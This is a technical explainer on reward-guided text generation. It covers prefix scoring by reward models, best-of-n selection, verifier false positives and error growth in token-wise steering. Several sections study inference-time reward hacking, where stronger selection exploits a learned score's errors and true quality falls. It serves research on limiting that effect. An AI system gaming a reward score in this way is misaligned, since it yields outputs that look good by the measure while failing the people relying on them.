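If a model nearly always produces a valid form unaided, rejection sampling is a better choice than a filter of doubtful accuracy. Without a filter, 98.1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval programs compiled, and about 84% of those were correct. Discarding the few programs that don't compile and sampling again would take little extra compute, and the compiler checks finished programs, so it doesn't need to predict how a partial one will continue.

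## How can a reward model guide a text that is still being written?

A compiler can check a finished program, but no comparable tool exists for qualities such as helpfulness, so developers use reward models. Most reward models are trained only on finished responses, so it is unclear what their scores mean for an unfinished one.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt instead of grading each one. The Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores by assuming that a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability

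σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A lead of 1 point thus means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small on average:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The network is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Many output one after every token, but the loss uses only the number after the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loss therefore doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished responses at all. In its extreme example, a reward model scores every prefix 0 and every finished response correctly. This model has the same loss as any other with the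 same final scores, but it has no effect on generation until the last token. In the toy model with β = 1, it would leave the first token at even odds and produce BB 44% of the time, compared with 69% under the target distribution.

### The score a prefix needs

The exact next-token rule multiplies a token's base probability by V(prefix + token), which for a reward is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions. Most reward-guided methods instead multiply it by exp(s/β), where s is some score for the extended prefix. The two rules agree if

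s(prefix) = β log V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where E is the average over completions. This quantity is often called the soft value. It differs from the reward model's score for the fragment, and also from the average final reward, E[r].

Suppose the base model opens a speech with a joke half the time and with a plain greeting otherwise. The joke works half the time, for a reward of 4, and otherwise falls flat, for a reward of 0. The greeting always leads to a reward of 2.5. Suppose also that the reward model scores both unfinished openings 0. With β = 1, the three scores give these results:

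| Score | Joke | Greeting | Probability of opening with the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the fragment | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Average final reward | 2 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Soft value | 3.33 | 2.5 | 70% |

Only the last row matches the target distribution. The average final reward undervalues the joke because it is calculated as if the base model would write the punchline unaided. But the guidance continues, and under the target 98% of speeches that open with the joke have a good punchline. The soft value accounts for this because it is the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty for the rest of the text, that steering can still achieve from this prefix.

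The gap between the soft value and the average depends on β. At β = 10, the joke's soft value is 2.20, close to its average of 2, and the greeting is slightly more likely. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches 4, the best reward that can follow the joke.

### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, avoided the problem of untrained prefix scores by training on every prefix, as FUDGE does. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on texts with labels between 0 and 1, such as two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. Their loss compares the network's prediction r_t after each token with the finished text's label r̂:

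loss = Σ t (r_t − r̂)² / Σ t

The factor t gives later predictions more weight because they are based on more of the text. Squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average label, so the network learns to predict approximately the average final reward for texts in the training collection.

Generation also resembles FUDGE's. The program takes the k most likely next tokens, usually 20 or 50, scores the prefix with each one added, and multiplies each token's base probability by exp(score/β) before drawing one.

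Deng and Raffel write the steering strength as a multiplier on the score, so their setting of 100 corresponds to β = 0.01 here. At that strength, the average can be far below the soft value. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either of two openings. One leads to a harmless text (reward 1) or a toxic one (reward 0) with equal probability, and the other always leads to a reward of 0.6. With average scores of 0.5 and 0.6, the program would almost always choose the second opening. The target distribution would give far more probability to the first, whose soft value is 0.99. Using the average is more cautious, which may be welcome for toxicity because later steering can fail.

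The method worked well in tests on GPT-2 Large. Without steering, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation among 25 for 25.7% of harmless prompts. DExperts reduced this to 2.1%, and reward-augmented decoding with 20 candidates at strength 100 reduced it to 0.5%. Perspective API had changed since Liu and colleagues' tests, so Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' output. Reward-augmented decoding had a perplexity of 13.7, compared with 32.4 for DExperts and 11.3 for the unsteered model. Part of its advantage over DExperts probably comes from keeping only 20 candidates, since perplexity rose to 19.0 with 50.

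### Using an ordinary reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, dispensed with the special training. Their method gives each of the k likeliest tokens the score

log p(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix + token)

where r is a reward model trained on finished responses and the weight w plays the part of 1/β. One version samples in proportion to the exponential of this score. The greedy version always takes the highest-scoring token, so it searches for one good text instead of sampling from a distribution. It raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy generation. GPT-4 preferred its output or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons.

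Later papers still use ARGS as a baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs the greedy version with 25 candidates and a weight w of 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark. Tuning w is hard to avoid because it has to suit the scale of the reward model's scores, which training doesn't fix.

### Controlled Decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the final reward. According to Rashid and colleagues, the base model writes complete responses, a full-text reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict those scores from partial responses. Because the base model writes the completions, the prefix scorer learns the average score over the right distribution, whereas Deng and Raffel's network learns an average over its training texts.

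But it is still an average of r. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their method samples from the solution to a token-by-token objective, which weighs the expected final reward against the KL penalty at each step. Rashid and colleagues point out that this solution does not match the next-token probabilities of the full-text target.

Averages have a practical advantage when there are several rewards. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a program can add the outputs of separate scorers, such as one for helpfulness and one for brevity, without assuming the rewards are independent. Soft values don't add in this way. Mudgal and colleagues report that combining scorers works without further training.

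They also found that a prefix scorer helped a base model it had not been trained for. Rashid and colleagues, however, say that every new base model requires retraining the scorer. Exact values depend on the base model, but using a scorer with somewhat inaccurate values can still lead to better token choices than using no scorer.

The block-by-block version of Controlled Decoding draws several candidate continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats from there. If a block is as long as the whole response, this is best-of-n, and shorter blocks bring it closer to token-by-token control. The method scores text only at the ends of blocks, so the scorer doesn't have to compare prefixes that differ by a single token.

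### Can a reward model score a fragment?

Rashid and colleagues' theorem shows that the usual loss doesn't determine prefix scores. The scores may still be good in practice, since a network may apply what it learned about full responses to partial ones. To test this, they compared ARGS with their own method, PARGS, which trains the reward model on prefixes. PARGS cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and treats the opening of the preferred response as preferred.

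With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores would give the log-odds that the first prefix leads to the preferred response. This still isn't the soft value, and the completions come from the preference data instead of the base model. Rashid and colleagues prove that each next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two different targets, one for each prefix length. They accept this mismatch to avoid summing over all completions.

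The table shows average rewards from a separate full-text reward model. DPO and PPO train the language model itself on preferences, and top-k is ordinary sampling.

| Method | Reddit summaries (GPT2-large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | General instructions (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
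| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73% of the time. But ARGS still did far better than ordinary sampling, so its prefix scores must have contained useful information. On dialogue, the difference between ARGS and PARGS was smaller than the standard error of either figure. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, beat both by a wide margin on dialogue and general instructions.

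In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence for scoring fragments. They used Llama-3.1-8B to generate responses to 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, then compared an ordinary preference model's scores for the partial and full responses. For responses of up to 128 tokens, divided into four blocks, the correlation between partial and full scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third.

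The correlation of 0.97 is high partly because about three quarters of the response is already available to score by then. It may also partly reflect differences between prompts, whereas guidance has to choose between continuations of the same prompt. After the first block, the correlation is 0.51, so the early score explains only about a quarter of the variation in the final one. Yet the choice matters most at the first block, where the scores of candidate blocks varied most. Their variance fell by nearly 46% by the second block and over 75% by the fourth.

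Quamar and colleagues' search method, AdaSearch, therefore tries more candidates early on. A typical schedule draws 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates for the four blocks and keeps the best each time, which generates as many tokens as drawing 30 complete responses. GPT-4.1 then compared the results with the base model's unguided responses. Averaged over eight models on the same dataset, the win rates were:

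| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70.5% |
| Blocks, more candidates later | 72.5% |
| Blocks, equal numbers | 75.4% |
| Blocks, more candidates early | 76.9% |

Most of the gain over best-of-30 came from choosing block by block, and the schedule added only 1.5 points. The reward model's scores for fragments were evidently useful at this block length, even though the model had no special training.

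### Training a reward model to predict its own final score

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how well standard reward models judge half a response by measuring how often they scored the first half of the preferred response higher than the first half of the rejected one. For most of the models tested, the rate was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

The contrast with AdaSearch may come from how the two tests obtained their scores. Nikulkov used the network's output midway through a full response, a position that the usual training loss ignores. Quamar and colleagues gave their reward model, DeBERTa, the fragment as a complete input, so it produced its score in the same position as during training. Their test also measured agreement with the model's own final score, which is easier to achieve than agreement with people.

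Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and adds two terms for each response. Write r_k for the score after token k and r_K for the final score:

- The lookahead term, Σ (r_k − r_K)², pulls every earlier score towards the final one.
- The smoothness term, Σ (r_{k−1} − r_k)², pulls each score towards the next one.

In both the lookahead and smoothness terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, the network could reduce these terms by making its final scores less accurate. The main experiments weighted the lookahead term at 0.01 and the smoothness term at 0.1.

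Both terms push a prefix's score towards the average final score given that prefix. The lookahead term does this directly, for the same reason as Deng and Raffel's squared error. The smoothness term does it by working backwards from the end, because if every score equals the average of the next one, it also equals the average of the final one. Reinforcement learning has used both approaches for decades to estimate the value of a position before the outcome is known.

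Nikulkov trained the models on 90% of a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Starting model | First halves, standard | First halves, coherent | Full responses, standard | Full responses, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
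| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

The larger models gained most, and accuracy on full responses hardly changed. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different models. The dataset's pairs may also be unusually easy to tell apart early. On the helpful and harmless dataset, a coherent Llama model trained on the same kind of data ranked only 66.1% of first halves correctly.

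The scores also show where a response goes wrong. One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 in place of the 8. The coherent model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the standard model's score fluctuated throughout.

The scores are still only approximate averages. Responses with high early scores tended to end even higher than predicted, and those with low early scores even lower, so the predictions were too close to the average. Nikulkov tested his models in reinforcement learning, not in guiding generation. Using one network instead of two cut peak memory by 27% without a noticeable loss of quality.

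His loss would also have to change to produce soft values. If the target were exp(r/β) instead of r, squared error would train the network to learn V itself. But when β is small, a few high rewards would dominate the average, so the network would need many examples to estimate it. The plain average is much easier to learn, which probably helps explain why it is popular.

### Scoring steps of reasoning

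A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of algebra. Sometimes people label the steps as right or wrong. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to label them with less human effort when the problem has a checkable answer. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

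This label has the same weakness as masking. A step from which one completion in eight succeeds gets the same label as one from which all eight do. The share of successful completions would be a better label, because it estimates the future value under a hard rule. It is also enough to calculate the soft value. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and v is the probability of finishing correctly, then

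V = 1 + v (e^(1/β) − 1)

The difference between the average reward and the soft value is therefore harmless for yes-or-no outcomes, provided that the program applies this formula.

Shen and colleagues average over several completions, but add a separate score for whether the step itself is valid. A step can be valid and lead nowhere, or contain a slip that the model later corrects. They also give a step less credit for a correct answer the further it is from the end, so their scores are not simple probabilities of success.

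When no answer key exists, they use a language model as the judge. It judges several completions of each step if these are easy to generate. Otherwise, as in a conversation that needs a real user, it judges the unfinished text. For general questions without clear steps, they fall back on an ordinary full-text reward model, which brings back the problem Rashid and colleagues identified. In their experiments, guided search helped most when the reward was checkable, while training the model was more effective with noisier, subjective rewards.

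Labels for individual steps can give a reward model a lot more information. Nikulkov tested models on ProcessBench, which measures how well they find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. A coherent 8B reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 44.9, slightly above the best comparable model at 43.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on labelled steps, scored 73.5. But some older models trained on step labels scored below 30, so the quality of the labels and training matters too.

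### The cost of scoring candidates

Token-by-token guidance has to score k candidates at every position. If the reward model reread the whole prefix each time, scoring 20 candidates at each of 100 positions would mean processing about 101,000 tokens. Deng and Raffel avoided this by using a reward model that reads only from left to right. Adding a token doesn't change the model's calculations for earlier tokens, so it can store those calculations and process just the 2,000 candidates. The memory needed for this storage also grows with k.

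The relative increase in computation depends on the sizes of the reward model and the base model. With 20 candidates and GPT-2 Small as the reward model, generation took 3.4 times the usual computation for GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times for LLaMA 65B. A reward model as large as the base model would raise the total to about 21 times the usual amount.

However, a small reward model can be less effective when it guides a language model from another family. At strength 100, LLaMA 7B still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 7.2% of prompts, compared with 0.5% for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that LLaMA did worse because it divides text into different tokens from GPT-2, which distorts the scores.

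Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS with ten candidates adds 47% to the computation needed to run Llama-2-7B, while best-of-10 adds 900%. The PARGS figure is probably too low, because it counts only the processing of each candidate's new token. Their reward model, DeBERTa, reads in both directions and so can't reuse its earlier calculations. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis that continues this work, proposes an algorithm with only a minor overhead.

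Choosing a block of tokens at a time takes far fewer scores than choosing one token at a time, but the base model has to generate more text. For a 128-token response, AdaSearch scores 120 blocks and generates 3,840 tokens. Scoring 20 candidates at every position takes 2,560 scores, but the base model generates only 128 tokens.

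## Why does selecting harder for a learned score eventually backfire?

Best-of-n draws n complete texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It did well in several of the comparisons above, but increasing n can backfire because of errors in the score, not a flaw in the procedure. Every reward model overrates some texts, and a larger pool makes it more likely that the text returned is one of them.

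### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Suppose that no two texts have the same score. Give each text a rank u, the share of the base model's output that scores no higher. If no single text is very likely, the ranks of base-model texts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n u^(n−1), while the base model's has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities:

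KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The average is over winners, for which log u is −1/n on average.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same text twice, as with most long replies.

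The win rate of best-of-n, which is how often it beats a single draw from the base model, is at most n/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, and n of them are in the pool.

| n | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

These are wins according to the score that picked the text. People might judge differently.

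### Best-of-n and the tilted target

Best-of-n samples from a different distribution than the target q*, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β). Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward changes q* but not best-of-n. It can also make a text at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, while the exponential has no fixed limit.

Best-of-n can still be very close to the target. In the toy model, best-of-4 produces BB 68% of the time, with an average reward of 1.44 and a KL divergence of 0.46, compared with 69%, 1.43 and 0.44 for the target at β = 1.

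*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two distributions approach each other for long texts in a simplified model whose tokens are independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends this to models with memory and shows that the per-token divergence between the distributions goes to zero. But n, the number of draws, has to grow exponentially with the text's length. Moving 0.1 units of KL per token over 100 tokens would take e¹⁰ draws, or about 22,000, so these theorems have little bearing on choosing among 16 long replies.

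A variant called soft best-of-n comes closer. It draws n texts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its output converges to q* as n grows.

### Why the winner disappoints

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

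Random error alone would not make selection backfire, however. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. When one text outscores another, half of the gap is then, on average, a real difference in quality. The top score tends to rise as the pool grows, so picking from a larger pool would keep improving quality, but on average by half as much as the scores suggest.

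True quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose that 99% of the base model's texts have a score equal to their true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% score 1 because of a flaw in the reward model, although their true quality is 0, so one of them is selected whenever the pool contains any.

| n | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
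|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

A perfect sampler would not help. Exact samples from q* have an average quality of 0.77 at β = 0.2, 0.82 at β = 0.1 and 0.49 at β = 0.01, so their quality also reaches the same maximum and then falls.

### The founding experiment

Measuring this effect with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model then generated n responses, a proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that response.

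The proxy's score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With the base model's average gold score set to zero, and d for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the results:

gold score = d (a − b d)

The coefficient a measures how fast selection helps at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors catch up. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The peak is at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak were at n = 16, for example, the gain would vanish at about n = 4,200. (The caption of one figure gives a/2b as the peak score, but the peak score is a²/4b.)

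Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a kind of test that few findings in this area have passed.

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More comparisons helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that their effect did not follow an equally clean law. A larger text generator gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's.

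Reinforcement learning also made the gold score rise and then fall, but along a different curve and with far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences.

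The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model stands in for a person. The proxies had a similar architecture and learned from its noiseless labels, so they may share some of its errors, in which case the experiment understates the problem. Gao and colleagues also caution that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what people label as better and what they want.

The curve also averages over many questions, and individual questions can look quite different. One was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for "A sponge", which is a reason not to take the gold model's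 scores too literally.

### How the error grows with n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse the same effect without assuming a particular curve. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on texts from the base model. Best-of-n makes a text at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the mean squared error on the selected texts is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n ε. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on average error is 0.1 at n = 4, 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.8 at n = 256. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow at about this rate.

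Even so, n has to be large enough for the pool to contain a good text. How large depends on coverage, which compares the base model with an ideal system. The coverage coefficient is the average of (ideal probability)/(base probability) over the ideal system's texts. If 2% of the base model's answers are correct, and the ideal system gives only those answers in the same relative proportions, the coefficient is 50. Best-of-n then needs more than 50 draws to do nearly as well as the ideal system, but at 50 draws with ε = 0.05, the limit on the average error is already 0.35. Selection is therefore riskiest on tasks that the base model rarely gets right, which are also the tasks where people need it most.

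Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves. Huang and colleagues propose a sampler whose loss shrinks in proportion to ε, which they prove is the best possible rate. Its target replaces the exponential weight with

weight = max(0, (r − t)/β)

Texts that score below the cutoff t get no weight. Above it, the weight grows linearly with the score, and t is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. This target follows from replacing the KL penalty with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in a text's probability more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, linear weighting can make a text at most about 11 times as likely, while exponential weighting can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. Huang and colleagues call their method pessimistic because it limits how much the sampler relies on any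 one high score. In the example with 1% flawed texts, the best choice of β gives an average quality of 0.85 instead of 0.82.

They tested it on several sets of problems with four reward models. This table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
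| Llama, 3B | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo, 7B | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The weakest reward model made best-of-n worse than no selection. With the two strongest, best-of-n still helped a lot at n = 8,192, and pessimism added nothing. The comparison favours the pessimistic sampler, since Huang and colleagues tuned its β but did not tune n for best-of-n. They acknowledge that many of the differences across their tasks are not statistically significant. They suspect this is because their tasks have only right and wrong answers, for which their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal.

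Later work has not settled how much pessimism helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that best-of-n's performance on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows, while its pessimistic variant kept improving. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that theorists should measure the win rate instead of the average true reward, because developers train and evaluate reward models on comparisons. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by this measure. Block also worked on the 2025 paper, so he is partly revising his own view. Best-of-n still suffers from reward hacking in their analysis, and they offer a modified version that provably doesn't.

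### Learned verifiers and false positives

For maths problems, the intended criterion is the hard rule "the solution is correct". Nobody can check this directly without knowing the answer, so developers train a network, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on GSM8K, a dataset they introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier on the labels. On new problems, they returned the highest-scoring of 100 solutions, which helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

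With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger pools included wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The labels were also imperfect, because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, which they take as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly crude cues.

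Instead of ranking solutions, a program can accept the first one that passes a threshold. This avoids selecting for the verifier's worst mistakes, but most accepted solutions can still be wrong if the base model rarely solves the problem. Suppose it does so 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Each draw then has a 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% chance of producing an accepted correct solution and a 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% chance of producing an accepted wrong one.

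| Draws allowed | Nothing accepted | Correct solution accepted | Wrong solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26.8% | 73.1% |

More draws make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but the share of accepted answers that are correct is 1.8/6.7, or 27%, in every row. In general, if the model is right with probability s and the verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions with probabilities t and f, this share is st / (st + (1 − s)f), which doesn't depend on the number of draws.

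Over a mixture of problems, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls as the number of draws grows. Suppose half the problems are like this one and the model solves the other half 50% of the time. With one draw, 86% of accepted answers are correct, because most of them are for the easier problems. With unlimited draws, the program answers every problem, and only 61% of its answers are correct. It also solves more problems in total, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

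*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code. The study used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. When that penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program, the best number was sometimes zero.

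*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows that checking only the final answer has a similar weakness. Manual checks found flawed solutions that reached correct answers at every n tested, and more of them on harder problems.

### Ways to limit the damage

Developers can select less hard, or they can combine several reward models in an ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If three models each overrate 1% of texts independently, all three will overrate only one text in a million. But if all three learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will overrate the same long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, whom Huang and colleagues cite, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

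Another option is to stop increasing n when true quality peaks, and Khalaf and colleagues give a condition for finding that point. Increasing n moves probability from texts ranked below e^(−1/n) to texts ranked above it, and the peak comes when this shift stops improving true quality. This threshold is the 94th percentile at n = 16 and the 99.6th at n = 256, so further gains depend on whether the reward model can still tell good from bad among the texts it scores highest. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the best n from a sample of texts with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run every time.

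The algorithm relies on a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This holds for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but Khalaf and colleagues state it too broadly, for any true reward. If good and bad texts alternate at ever higher scores, quality can change direction several times as n grows. They also call reward hacking inevitable, although their theorem allows for steady improvement. A bigger practical problem is that the best n can differ between prompts, and a developer usually knows it only on average, if at all.

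Keeping β larger has a similar effect to stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In soft best-of-n, a larger β spreads the choice over more of the pool. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a reward model they had deliberately made wrong about its top 5% of responses. From around 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. If the score was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was to ignore it and use the base model.

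*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from applying soft best-of-n to models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error. Huang and colleagues also note that, in theory, the KL-regularised target can fall short of their guarantee whatever the value of β.

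All of these remedies limit the harm from the score's errors without removing the errors themselves. An exact check eliminates false positives. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if it is valid. It may reject or time out on some good proofs, but this only means that more samples must be drawn. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, and most tasks have no such checker.

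When a check can't be exact, making it stricter can still help a great deal. In the example where the model solves the problem 2% of the time, cutting the verifier's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 27% to 95%. The program would need about 53 draws per accepted answer instead of 15.

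## How do small errors in the guidance grow with length?

Even when the criterion is exactly right, a program has to steer by an estimate of the future value V. When it steers token by token, even estimates that are all within 10% of the true value can produce errors that build up over a long text, until the output has little in common with the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with two simple examples and propose a sampler that deletes tokens as well as adding them.

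### A small bias repeated at every letter

In the first example, the base model writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the rule forbids c. A prefix without a c has V = (2/3)^(letters left), so the target distribution uses a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate is correct except after an a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. At every position the program then gives a a weight of 1 + ε and b a weight of 1, so the probability of an a is

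(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4% instead of 50%. The table shows what happens as the text gets longer.

| Letters (H) | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, steered | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

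The surplus of a's is about εH/4, while the standard deviation of their number is about √H/2. The surplus is therefore about ε√H/2 standard deviations, and the total variation distance grows in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1. If texts become four times as long, the error in the estimate has to halve to keep the distance the same.

The error is much larger for some individual texts. The text of 100 a's is 105 times as likely as it should be, although no estimate was off by more than 10%. The output never contains a c, so counting rule violations would not reveal this error.

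### An estimate that comes one step late

In the second example, the base model writes H random bits, and the criterion multiplies a text's weight by e for each 1 it contains. This is the exponential weight for a reward equal to the share of 1s, with β = 1/H. Under the target distribution, each bit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the correct value for the prefix one bit shorter. This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the truth, but it is the same whether the newest bit is a 0 or a 1, so the program writes 50% 1s, the same as the base model without steering. The average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the target, and this gap doesn't shrink with length.

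The estimate still contains useful information, because one step later it shows whether the previous bit was a good choice. But a program that can only add tokens can't go back and change that bit.

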